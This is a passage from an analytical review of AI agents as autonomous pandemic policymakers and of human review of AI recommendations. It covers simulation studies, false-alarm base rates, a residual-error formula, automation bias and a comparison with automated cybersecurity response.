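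Even by the agent's own scores, vaccinating at full strength would have been better than doing nothing. It would have reduced infections and deaths at no economic cost, because the cost formula counts closures and quarantine but not vaccination. The do-nothing policy is therefore not Pareto-optimal. The agent seems to have missed this improvement, perhaps because it tended to raise and lower all its measures together. Chen and Zilka did not test the agent against the policies that governments actually chose, so their results can't show whether it would have done better.

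### A language model as mayor

A language model needs no training in the simulator, because it brings what it has learned from text. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, play Jennifer, the mayor of a city of one million people. Every simulated week goes as follows:

1. The model receives last week's cases, the current level of business restrictions, and the cases and restrictions from five earlier weeks, which the software draws at random with a preference for recent ones.
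2. It forecasts the coming week's cases if the city were fully open.
3. It chooses a restriction level between 0 and 100%, forecasts cases at that level, and gives its reasons in a sentence or two.
4. An SEIR simulator applies the level for seven days.

Nobody approves the level of restrictions, so the response is fully autonomous, though the city is imaginary. At the start, each infected person infects two others on average, and a complete shutdown cuts transmission by 80%. The epidemic therefore stops growing once restrictions reach about 63% of a complete shutdown.

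Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tried two versions of the city. In one, residents change their behaviour only when the mayor orders them to. In the other, they also become careful when cases rise. In both, the model mostly tightened restrictions after cases had gone up. When the researchers added a paragraph to the prompt about how epidemics grow and respond to restrictions, the model acted earlier and more strongly, and the year's infections fell by about a third.

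A ten-agent ensemble asked the model ten times each week and averaged the answers, which should cancel out the occasional bad one. With the extra paragraph, the ensemble did best of all in the city where only orders change behaviour, with half as many infections as the plain single agent. Without the paragraph, infections were about a third higher than with the single agent in that city, and slightly higher in the city with careful residents.

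One explanation from Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan is that a single agent's bad answer can drag down the average. If nine agents output restrictions of 65% and one outputs 0%, the average is 58.5%, just low enough for the epidemic to grow again. But a single agent that made the same mistake one week in ten would do about as much damage, so this can't be the full explanation. They also suggest that averaging makes policy slower to change. That seems more likely, because the previous week's level was the strongest predictor of each week's restrictions.

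Unlike real advice, the extra paragraph was certain to be true, because it described the feedback in that simulator, including whether residents would take care without being told to. In a real outbreak, the mayor's advisers would have to guess, and some would guess wrong.

### One agent for each state

In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave each of several US states its own language-model agent. Although the title calls the agents assistants, their plans take effect in the simulation without anyone's approval. The simulator is an SEIQRD model, which adds quarantined and dead people to the usual groups. The researchers fitted it to COVID-19 data from April to December 2020.

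These agents decide when travellers arrive in the main experiment, and they do not order any closures. The number of people coming from each of the other states over six weeks is fixed, and the agent chooses how to spread them out, for example by admitting few at first and more later. The agents also tell one another which risks they expect and which measures they plan.

In Arizona, Mississippi, New Mexico, Texas and Virginia, Shi and colleagues compared the agents' plans with what actually happened, an expert rule that adjusted travel as the figures changed, and a random policy. The agents' plans led to 25.7% fewer infections and 34.0% fewer deaths than the actual outcome. The expert rule also did better than the actual outcome, though by less, and the random policy did worse. The paper's abstract gives different reductions, 39.0% for infections and 27.0% for deaths, perhaps because they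 come from a larger experiment with 20 states.

Shi and colleagues tested their agents with six models (two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, Google's Gemini-2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1-Mini). The agents generally beat actual policy with all six, although the weaker models gave more variable results. Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones might do better.

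Another measure let each agent halve the arrivals from one other state for two weeks, but the travellers it turned away went elsewhere. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas but rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia. The diversion did no harm when all the agents picked the same risky state, but they did not always do so. An official in Texas who reviewed only the Texas plan would have had no reason to object to it.

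### Where the errors come from

Bad data affects both kinds of agent, but the simulations mostly leave it out. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's mayor gets a perfect count of new cases. Shi and colleagues' agents also get the number of people who are infected but not yet infectious, which no health department can count, and the average daily travel for the next six weeks, taken from records of what people later did. The language models had also learned from text written after 2020, so they may have known how the pandemic went in Texas. In a real outbreak, the figures could be a week old and far too low, so an agent that does well with perfect figures may restrict too late.

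Data can also be mislabelled. The mayor's prompt gives 700 cases a week as a yardstick for an ordinary flu season. It then gives a figure for the new disease, labelled as the number of cases in the past week, but according to the paper's description this is the daily average. When the new disease is causing 4,900 cases a week, the prompt therefore shows "700", and the model may treat the outbreak like ordinary flu. All versions of the mayor had the same prompt, so comparisons between them are still valid, but the mislabelled figure could be one reason why the mayor reacted late. A person might make the same mistake, but would probably discover it during the first phone call to a hospital.

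An agent that relies on a wrong epidemic model will choose the best policy for the model rather than for the real disease. Chen and Zilka checked their simulator against real epidemics, which they say few others do. Its total number of infections was off by 29% for the United Kingdom, 38% for Italy, 79% for New Zealand and 91% for the United States. The two older kinds of simulator they tested were off by factors of 150 or more. But changing the number of daily contacts per person from 10 to 11 raises the new simulator's average error from 39% to 147%, and no government knows its citizens' contacts that precisely.

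Chen and Zilka also changed a few settings to represent other diseases (polio, influenza and measles), but they had no data on real outbreaks to compare the results with. They set polio's death rate at 23%, although most people who catch polio have no symptoms. With a death rate that high, it is unsurprising that the agent chose very strong measures.

The simulator of Shi and colleagues may exaggerate the role of travel. They report that the agents cut infections by as much as 63.7% in a single state just by changing the weeks in which the same number of travellers arrived. That is a large effect given that the virus was already spreading inside these states, because visitors usually matter most before local spread begins. If the simulator does exaggerate the role of travel, an agent that relied on it would focus on state borders and neglect transmission within states, such as at workplaces.

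An agent with good data and a good model can still pursue the wrong objective. Abdollahi and colleagues used a score that rewards recoveries, and only people who have been infected can recover. The published formula does not make clear whether "infection" means current cases or all cases so far. If it means current cases, a person who falls ill and recovers raises the count by one, then lowers it again and earns the agent a bonus. The agent would score higher if many people had a mild illness than if nobody caught it. If it means all cases so far, the cumulative score could hardly be above zero, because each recovery would come with an infection that counts twice as much. The reported scores are positive, which fits the first reading better. The agent's higher score therefore does not by itself show that fewer people fell ill.

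A score that leaves out the harm restrictions do encourages unnecessary restrictions, while one that counts only the economy encourages missing necessary ones, as Chen and Zilka's do-nothing policy shows. A language model's objective is in its prompt, which is easier to read than a score but less precise. The mayor's instructions are to keep the city open by default and restrict it only when cases "clearly justify" doing so, so the model has to decide every week what "clearly" means.

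Unstable output is a problem mainly for language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt. In early tests, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan found GPT-4 inconsistent. GPT-5 nano was more reliable, but users can't turn down the randomness of its answers.

The clearest measurement comes from *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, operated the open-source epidemic simulator Epydemix through the coding tool Claude Code. The agent does not set policy, but an official could easily base a decision on its figures. Its task was to compare vaccination strategies against a new respiratory virus in Italy, with 55,000 hospital beds available. The prompt described rapid vaccination only as "a high constant per-capita vaccination rate".

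In four runs with the same prompt, the estimated peak demand for beds under rapid vaccination ranged from 1,090 to 45,161, mainly because the agent had to decide what daily vaccination rate counted as "high". It chose 0.5% of people a day in one run and between 1.0 and 1.3% in the other three. Epydemix checks the settings before a simulation starts, but it can reject only invalid values, and all of these are valid. Without vaccination, where the agent had less to decide, the peaks ranged from about 94,800 to 99,100.

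Gozzi and colleagues ran the study four more times without the interface they had built for the agent. The numbers varied across the eight runs, but every run found that the same strategies would keep Italy within its hospital capacity. That agreement depended on the threshold: with a capacity of 40,000 beds, one of the eight runs would have found rapid vaccination insufficient. A fully autonomous system does only one run unless someone has told it to do more and compare the results.

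### Why a win in a simulator is not an error rate

The simulator studies usually report total infections or a total score at the end, and they do not count wrong decisions. A program that shut down Jennifer's city completely in the first week and never reopened it would produce fewer infections than any of Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's agents. But it would be wrong in most weeks of the year, because the shutdown would continue long after the virus had gone.

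Running more simulations does not correct an error in the model. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan ran 80 simulated years, which shows how much chance affects the results if their model is right. If the real disease spreads differently, all 80 are wrong in the same way.

These five studies give reasons to think that automated policymakers can be useful, and they show several ways in which the agents fail. But they don't show whether a system would be wrong in 2% of its decisions or in 30%, so anyone weighing errors against delay has to assume a figure. To measure the error rate, researchers would have to record what a system proposes in real outbreaks before anyone knows how they turn out, then judge each proposal on the evidence available that day.

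### False alarms when emergencies are rare

Even a low, known error rate can be misleading, because most signals that reach a health department are harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system assesses 1,000 signals in a year, such as a rise in school absences or a cluster of coughs in emergency rooms, and 5 of them are real emergencies. The system acts on every signal it classifies as real. Its sensitivity is 95%, meaning it recognises 95% of the real emergencies, and its false-positive rate is 2%, meaning it wrongly acts on 2% of the other signals.

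| | Real emergencies | Other signals | All signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| System acts | 4.75 | 19.9 | about 25 |
| System does nothing | 0.25 | 975.1 | about 975 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

About 20 of the system's roughly 25 actions are mistakes, even though it judges about 98% of all signals correctly. A system that never acted would judge about 99.5% of them correctly but miss every emergency, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a system's usefulness.

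Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only a quarter of a correct action. The false-positive rate matters far more, and it would have to fall below 0.5% before most actions were correct.

The same detector's actions are also more often correct when emergencies are common. If 50 of the 1,000 signals are real, it takes about 47 correct actions and 19 false ones, so fewer than a third of its actions are mistakes. The number of false alarms hardly changes, but they make up a much smaller share of its actions. Developers who test a system on records from 2020, when a cluster of coughs often did mean COVID-19, will therefore see a much smaller share of mistaken actions than a health department will in a quiet year.

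The harm from 20 false actions depends on the action. If the system asks a laboratory to test a few more samples, the false actions waste some staff time. If it closes schools, each false closure makes parents find childcare for no reason, and they may be slower to comply in a real emergency.

A second test before the system acts could remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, fewer than one of the 20 false actions would remain, while about 4.5 of the 5 real emergencies would still get a response. The second test has to use different evidence, such as a new laboratory sample, because running the same program again on the same absence figures would probably produce the same 20 false alarms.

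## What human review catches, what it misses and what it spoils

People make mistakes when they decide without a machine, and they use the same judgement when they review a machine's recommendations. Their policy errors are as hard to count as a system's, but experts' forecasts are easier to score because the outcome eventually becomes known.

### How well experts forecast COVID-19

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 UK experts in April 2020, most of them statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians. Their median forecast was 30,000 UK deaths from COVID-19 by the end of the year, and the official count was 75,346. The second wave explains only part of the gap, because the model of England's lockdown dates described earlier estimated 48,600 deaths in the first wave alone.

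The experts were also too confident. For each of four questions about deaths, infections and fatality rates, they gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Only 36% of the experts gave a range that contained the number of deaths, and the best result on any question was 57%. Among members of the public, the figure for deaths was 10%, so expertise did help. Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and the scientists who advised the government may have done better.

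Pooling many forecasts helps with overconfidence. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* combined the answers of US experts in five surveys between 16 March and 4 May 2020. The combined forecasts ran from 150,000 to just over 250,000 deaths by the end of the year, which was again too low. The reported total was 336,802, but all five 90% ranges contained it. Ranges that wide are hard to act on, though. The one from 16 March started at 6,000 deaths.

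A wrong forecast does not necessarily lead to the wrong policy. An expert who expected 30,000 deaths and one who expected 75,000 could both have recommended a lockdown. But an official who is confident in a forecast that is far too low may reject a system's correct recommendation to act.

### The residual-error formula

The share of decisions still wrong after review depends on three rates: the system's error rate e, the share d of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and the share f of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects or makes worse.

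residual error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part of the formula is the wrong recommendations that get past the reviewer, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. The table applies the formula to 1,000 recommendations from a system that is wrong 10% of the time. Both reviewers in the table are hypothetical examples.

| | Good reviewer (d = 65%, f = 0.5%) | Poor reviewer (d = 20%, f = 2%) |
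|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Corrected | 65 | 20 |
| Still wrong | 35 | 80 |
| Right recommendations spoilt | 4.5 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 39.5 (about 4%) | 98 (9.8%) |

The poor reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations and reduces the number of errors by two. If each check takes an hour, that is 500 hours of review for each error avoided.

Review reduces the number of errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f. The poor reviewer meets this condition only when the system is wrong more than about 9% of the time. If the developers cut the system's error rate to 5%, the same reviewer would raise it to 5.9%. The good reviewer remains useful until the system's error rate falls below about 0.8%.

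The formula gives every error the same weight. A reviewer who stops one needless lockdown and blocks three useful requests for laboratory tests has increased the residual error but probably reduced the harm.

### Reviewers who noticed the errors

The best evidence from real work comes from child protection, and it is several years old. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each call from 1 to 20 for risk. The program labels some high-risk calls "mandatory", and screeners need a supervisor's approval to dismiss those. A technical fault sometimes caused the program to read a zero where the records contained something else, and to display the wrong score.

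De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake, so they dismissed 43% of the mistaken ones. Much of this apparently respectable value of d came from a general willingness to ignore the label, since screeners also dismissed about a third of all labelled calls.

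The screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Later visits to the families supported these choices, with social workers accepting more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

These figures can't be used directly in the formula. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as wrong if correct data would have produced a different one, but that doesn't show whether a child was in danger. The county also never expected its screeners to follow every score, because a score leaves out much of what a caller says.

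De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. The screeners could hear the call and open the original records, including entries the program had misread, and they had learned the job before the program existed. The study examined past decisions, so it could not test either explanation.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, on debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person being sued had not responded. The court is supposed to check that the creditor's paperwork meets a list of legal requirements before it orders payment. The researchers trained 66 law students to do this and gave each 12 cases, with at most 10 minutes per case. A randomly chosen group also saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the paperwork.

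Students with the AI system were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than unaided students and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the system's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students would have avoided. They were about one percentage point more accurate than the system alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

The assistance helped more with some errors than others. In 18 of the reviews in each group, the creditor's request did not match its original complaint. Unaided students noticed this in 11 reviews and assisted students in 17. But six reviews in each group had a gap in the record of who had owned the debt, and each group found only three of these gaps. A quotation from the file may help less with ownership because checking it takes more reasoning than comparing two amounts.

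This experiment shows that a hybrid response can be faster and more accurate than people working alone. It also suggests that how long review takes depends partly on the system's design, because checking a quotation is quicker than searching 55 pages for it.

### Reviewers who followed the machine

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to take an unnecessary measure because the system recommended it, or to overlook an emergency because the system raised no alarm.

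Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports severe effects in an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. All of them saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither.

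AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants given the most accurate AI predictions were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases than they were without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they were 96% to 120% worse. A drop of more than 100% presumably means that they worried more about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

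Participants followed the AI's prediction even in some of these cases that were easy for those working without it, though they had the knowledge to correct it. The highlighted data made little difference, even when they contradicted the prediction. These results cover only the extremes of AI performance, so they don't show how much harm the predictions would do on an ordinary ward.

It is unclear why the nurses did so much worse than the child-protection screeners, who could also see the underlying data. Experience may be part of the reason, since most of the nursing participants were undergraduates and the screeners had worked without a program, although the researchers say in AI Frontiers that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake. The display may also have mattered. It showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which one of the researchers, Michael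 Rayo, said "swept everything else away".

An official reviewing an outbreak alert may also have very little time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 316 people solved logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation before they decided. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. People under time pressure overrelied on the AI more when its recommendation came first than in the other conditions, and they also answered faster. People without time pressure did not show this pattern.

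In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked with and without a timer in turn. Time pressure changed their behaviour when they first met it, but removing it later had little effect. If that is also true of officials, reviewers who are rushed during the worst week of an outbreak may keep accepting recommendations too readily after the pressure eases. However, the experiment used a fictional task about alien medicine, so it is weak evidence of how officials would behave.

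The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people, AI and the two together performed the same task. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

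| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

So people usually did better with an AI's help, but the combination usually did worse than a good AI alone. One team in the sample used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. People must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55% and the combination 69%. Here people must have replaced at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers with wrong ones,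 and more if they also corrected any of its errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, review will become less useful as systems become better than their reviewers at the task, at least when the reviewer has no information that the system lacks. AI has also improved a great deal since the experiments were done several years ago.

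However, "whichever was better alone" is a harsh standard for a pandemic. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could see afterwards whether the people or the AI had done better. When a new virus appears, a health department does not know whether its epidemiologists or its software will be more accurate. A combination that is slightly worse than the better of the two may still be safer if it avoids relying entirely on the worse one.

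People can also trust a system too little. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it raises f. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting. Pandemic decisions involve both. An official may too readily accept a system's conclusion that a cluster of coughs is influenza, then dismiss its correct forecast that hospitals will be full in a month. False alarms would make algorithm aversion worse. After a year in which about 20 of a system's 25 alarms were false, as in the earlier example, an official could easily reject a real one.

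### Why the catch rate falls

A reviewer's d can be high in one job and low in another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites research in which error detection depended on workload, how common errors were, the reviewer's incentives and the information that came with each output. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a 2026 simulation study, cites literature reviews that attribute over-reliance to complex tasks, mental load and the effort of checking.

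Heavy workload may help explain why the Los Angeles court misses defects. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment, and the court had granted all six. The unaided law students rejected cases like these in 8 of 11 reviews, but they had up to 10 minutes and a checklist. The numbers are small, the checklist may have mattered as much as the time, and the court was checking creditors' paperwork rather than a machine's advice. But a health officer would have similarly little time, less than five minutes per plan, if the planning system from Shanghai sent her 100 outbreak plans to approve in an eight-hour day.

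*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents approve the same kind of request so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper that draws on other researchers' studies, and much of the evidence on AI agents comes from programmers.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. If a system makes 20 recommendations a day and 1% are wrong, the reviewer sees one error a week on average and agrees with the system the rest of the time. She may never find out about the errors she missed, so she has little chance to improve.

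A better system may also make errors that are harder to see. Reynolds gives a hypothetical example from legal research in which weak systems make up court cases and strong systems leave out a relevant one. Any reviewer can discover a made-up case by looking it up, but an omission leaves nothing in the text that looks wrong. If so, a catch rate measured on a mixture of systems would overstate how often reviewers catch the best systems' errors.

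Suppose, for illustration, that a new version of the software halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but its remaining errors are subtler, so the good reviewer's d falls from 65% to 30%. If f stays at 0.5%, the formula gives a residual error of about 4%, the same as before. A department that assumed d would stay at 65% would expect only about 2.2%.

Reviewers are especially likely to miss what the system leaves out. The better draft from the Shanghai system still omitted about one essential action in six. An official who checks whether each listed task makes sense could approve them all without noticing what is missing. To catch the omissions, she would need her own list, or at least enough experience to remember what should be there.

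Missing data can have the same effect. If a hospital's reports fail to arrive, the system may count no cases there and recommend doing nothing. A reviewer who looks only at the system's dashboard will see no cases either. A reviewer who phones the hospital might catch the error, much as the screeners did when they opened the original records. But phoning takes time, so the reviews that catch the most errors may also cause the most delay.

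Lost practice is a problem that develops more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that this is happening with AI agents, citing studies that link long-term use of AI with weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. Some of this evidence is preliminary, and none of it gives a figure for how much d would fall after a year or two of relying on a system.

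Pandemics are too rare to give health officials much practice, so they learn mostly from ordinary outbreaks of measles, influenza and food poisoning. If a system takes over those decisions because they are routine, the people who review its recommendations in a pandemic may have made few decisions themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar question about screeners hired after the program was introduced, but their data could not answer it.

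### What does not carry over to a pandemic

None of these experiments tested the approval of a pandemic measure, so their catch rates can't serve as estimates of d for a health department. One reason is that the researchers could tell which recommendations were wrong.

| Setting | What made a recommendation wrong | In a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Child-protection calls | The program had misread its data | The same fault can happen |
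| Debt cases | It disagreed with most of the trained annotators | Experts may disagree about what the rules should be |
| Intensive care | It did not match what happened to the patient | What happens depends on the measure taken |
| Alien puzzles | It broke the puzzle's rules | No complete set of rules exists |

The child-protection study probably applies best to pandemic response, at least for errors caused by bad data. A health officer with her own sources could notice that a system's case count is wrong, just as a screener could notice a missing record. She would find it much harder to notice that the system had overestimated the effect of closing schools, because no record shows the true effect. If the schools close and few people fall ill, the closure may have worked or may have been unnecessary.

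Pandemic reviewers also work under different conditions. The nurses and students decided alone and did not answer to voters, while a school closure may need approval from an epidemiologist, a lawyer and a mayor. Several reviewers could catch more errors than one if they look at different evidence, but each could also spoil a correct recommendation. A mayor may also reject a closure because parents oppose it, even though she believes it is medically right. That is either an error added by review or the purpose of having an elected official decide, depending on how much weight one gives to the parents' reasons.

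An average over hundreds of patient cases is also a poor guide to a lockdown that a government considers only once or twice. For frequent decisions, such as quarantining individual travellers, a department could measure its own d and f by having independent experts judge a sample of recommendations before and after review.

Asking the reviewers how well they are doing would not be enough. The nurses did not reliably recognise when the predictions were wrong, and people can misjudge even their own speed. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

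## Direct comparisons of human, hybrid and automatic response

A health department deciding whether to remove human review would want to compare the decision latency and policy error of human, hybrid and automatic response on the same outbreaks. A search of preprints and the medical literature found no study that reports these figures for a pandemic, whether measured, simulated or assumed. One may exist, but for now the evidence has to come from partial comparisons and other fields.

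The simulated policymakers described earlier had no reviewers. Shi and colleagues varied how often their agents changed policy, and all four frequencies led to similar total deaths in Virginia, but they didn't test what a reviewer would have caught. *Automated Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2022) recommends that a person check every forecast before release, because even well-calibrated software can produce implausible curves, but it leaves measuring the effect of that check to future research.

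Some outbreak studies compare people with software on speed or error. In *Outbreak definition by change point analysis*, experts looked for outbreaks in graphs of case numbers at an average of 56 graphs an hour, so one expert would need 15 hours for 840. The slowest algorithm took 25 minutes and the fastest just over 3. The paper also cites an online survey in which 69 experts needed about three months to agree on the outbreaks in 34 graphs. At 56 an hour, one expert could read them in under 40 minutes, so nearly all of the three months must have been spent reaching the experts, waiting for them and getting them to agree.

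*Artificial intelligence enhances genomic surveillance in healthcare outbreak investigations* compares a program with hospital staff who read patients' charts to find out how an infection spread. The program found 223 of the 292 links that staff found, or 76%. It also worked faster and, in 3.8% of cases, found routes of transmission that staff had missed. The 76% measures agreement with staff, so every disagreement counts against the program, even if the staff were wrong.

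At least one hybrid response was used in a real pandemic. *Application of an Artificial Intelligence Trilogy to Accelerate Processing of Suspected Patients* describes a Taiwanese hospital where doctors screened 643 people for COVID-19 using a decision algorithm on a tablet and software that read chest X-rays. The hospital also sent these patients to a separate quarantine station, so any time saved can't be credited to the software alone.

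### A simulated response to computer attacks

The closest comparison of speed and error comes from computer security. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company of 200 people that suffered 73 attacks in a day and a half. Detection software raises an alert when it sees suspicious activity, and the company then has to decide whether to isolate the account or machine involved. Canale tried three policies:

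- A person reviews every alert, after a delay that the simulator draws at random from an assumed distribution based on working hours.
- A language model reads every alert. If it is at least 80% confident that the activity is malicious, the system isolates the target at once. If it judges the activity harmless, the system closes the alert. The remaining alerts go to a person.
- A stricter version of the automatic policy requires 95% confidence.

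Human review contained 32 attacks at a median of 28.7 minutes and required 76 reviews a day. The first automatic policy contained 17 at a median of 8.9 minutes and required 6 reviews a day. It isolated 16 targets a day, 2 of them harmless, such as an engineer acting unusually because she was handling an emergency.

Neither policy could contain more than 39 attacks, because the other 34 never raised an alert. The automatic policy fell much further short of 39 because the language model closed alerts on real attacks. Canale tested two Google models on this run. One model left 12 of the 39 attacks with no open alert and the other left 17, so nobody was going to review those attacks. The models also closed about 90% of the false alarms, which is why people had so little left to review.

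Each median covers only the attacks that its policy contained. Nobody stops the attacks that the model dismisses, but they don't raise the automatic policy's median time. Human review contained most of the 39 attacks that raised an alert, while the automatic policy contained fewer than half.

The stricter policy isolated 14 targets a day, of which 1.3 were harmless. It took 0.7 fewer wrongful actions a day, but also about 1.3 fewer correct ones. Requiring more confidence before acting also does not help stop an attack whose alerts the model has already closed.

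The result probably overstates how well the human reviewers would perform. Canale reports no errors by them, and real analysts would surely dismiss some real attacks. The assumed delay, however, is plausible. *SherAgent* (2026) reports a user study in which analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert. At that rate, 76 reviews a day would take 13 to 25 hours of work, so the company would need several analysts.

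A separate test makes it less likely that the dismissals were a quirk of one system. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five ways of having a language model investigate security alerts. Of 225 alerts on real attacks, 32 were caught by all five approaches and 26 by none. Whether the model caught the other 167 depended on how it investigated. If a company passed an alert to a person whenever any of the five approaches flagged it, people would see 199 of the real alerts and 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones. That is far more work than 6 reviews a day, but it would recover most of the attacks that a single approach might dismiss.

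### A dismissed alert and a dismissed outbreak

Suppose a hospital reports three patients with severe pneumonia of unknown cause. An automated system compares the report with thousands of others from past winters, classifies it as seasonal illness and closes it. The health department takes no action, and its records show no delay because it never had a decision to make. If the department judges the system only by how quickly it responds to the outbreaks it recognises, it will rate the system highly without counting this case.

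The comparison between computer attacks and outbreaks is weaker once a signal has been dismissed. *SherAgent*'s sample of 596 alerts suggests that most computer attacks are over within four hours, so a system that dismisses an attack may never get another chance to detect it. A growing outbreak sends more patients to hospital and gives the system more chances, but the response is delayed in the meantime. If the next report arrives a week later and infections double every three days, there will be about five times as many infections by then. A system that dismisses the second report for the same reason as the first would lose another week.

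The two settings differ even more in their false actions. A company can restore an engineer's access as soon as someone notices the mistake, but a health department cannot give people back the days they spent in quarantine. The simulation also had about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, whereas outbreak emergencies are rare, so a much larger share of a health department's automatic actions would probably be mistaken, as in the earlier example of 1,000 signals.

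Canale concludes that automatic action is suitable only when the system is very confident and a mistake would do little damage. Ordering an extra laboratory test might meet both conditions, but closing a city's schools would not.

### Where automatic systems did better than people

Two studies report that an automatic system did better than people on a task with a limited set of options and an answer known in advance. Both results depend heavily on which people the system was compared with.

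Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), in *Structured AI decision-making in disaster management*, tested a system that labels posts and pictures from disasters. It assigns up to five labels in turn: whether a social media post is informative, what kind of help it concerns, and how bad the damage looks in the post, in a satellite image and in a drone image. Image and text classifiers give each possible label a confidence score, and a reinforcement-learning agent then picks a label or requests more data.

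The agent was right 88% of the time and the human participants 63.34%, a gap of about 25 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 38.93% higher accuracy is the relative difference. Most of the gap came from the classifiers, because simply choosing the label with the highest score was right 82% of the time.

Dcruz and colleagues recruited 61 participants through social media and close contacts: 12 stakeholders involved in rescue or relief, 19 disaster victims and 30 volunteers. The stakeholders were right 65% of the time, about the same as the victims, so experience in rescue or relief doesn't seem to have helped much with the task. Participants saw the posts and images but not the classifiers' scores, so the study did not test a hybrid response.

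The answer key may also have put the human participants at a disadvantage. Dcruz and colleagues merged some categories to simplify the classifiers' training, so "minor damage" counted as major damage in a satellite image but as no damage in a drone image. The classifiers learned this from thousands of examples, while the participants had only a short practice section. The paper also reports a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 test runs but an average score of 1.4, and these figures cannot both be right. The agent probably labelled the images better than these participants, but that does not show that it would manage a disaster better than an experienced official. The study does not report decision times.

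The second study is a better test of speed. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on virtual patients in a program for training doctors. The patient's condition can worsen while the model computes its next step, and the time limit is 20 minutes. The model chose every test and treatment without anyone's approval. It treated each of three emergencies (pneumonia, stroke and heart failure) 60 times.

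The model completed 95.0% of its runs, in an average of 303 seconds. Student users completed 89.3% of 14,613 sessions, in an average of 484 seconds. These figures understate the model's lead because most of the student sessions used the stroke case, which was the easiest. If each case is weighted equally, the students' completion rate is about 75%.

The students' level of training is unknown because the company behind the program supplied records that identify users only as student accounts. Some may not have been using the program for a course. Meincke and colleagues also asked one emergency physician to try each case once. The physician completed two cases, in 547 seconds on average, and ran out of time on the heart failure case, probably because the menus were unfamiliar. The researchers' software pressed the buttons for the model, so some of the model's speed reflects easier controls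 rather than faster medical decisions.

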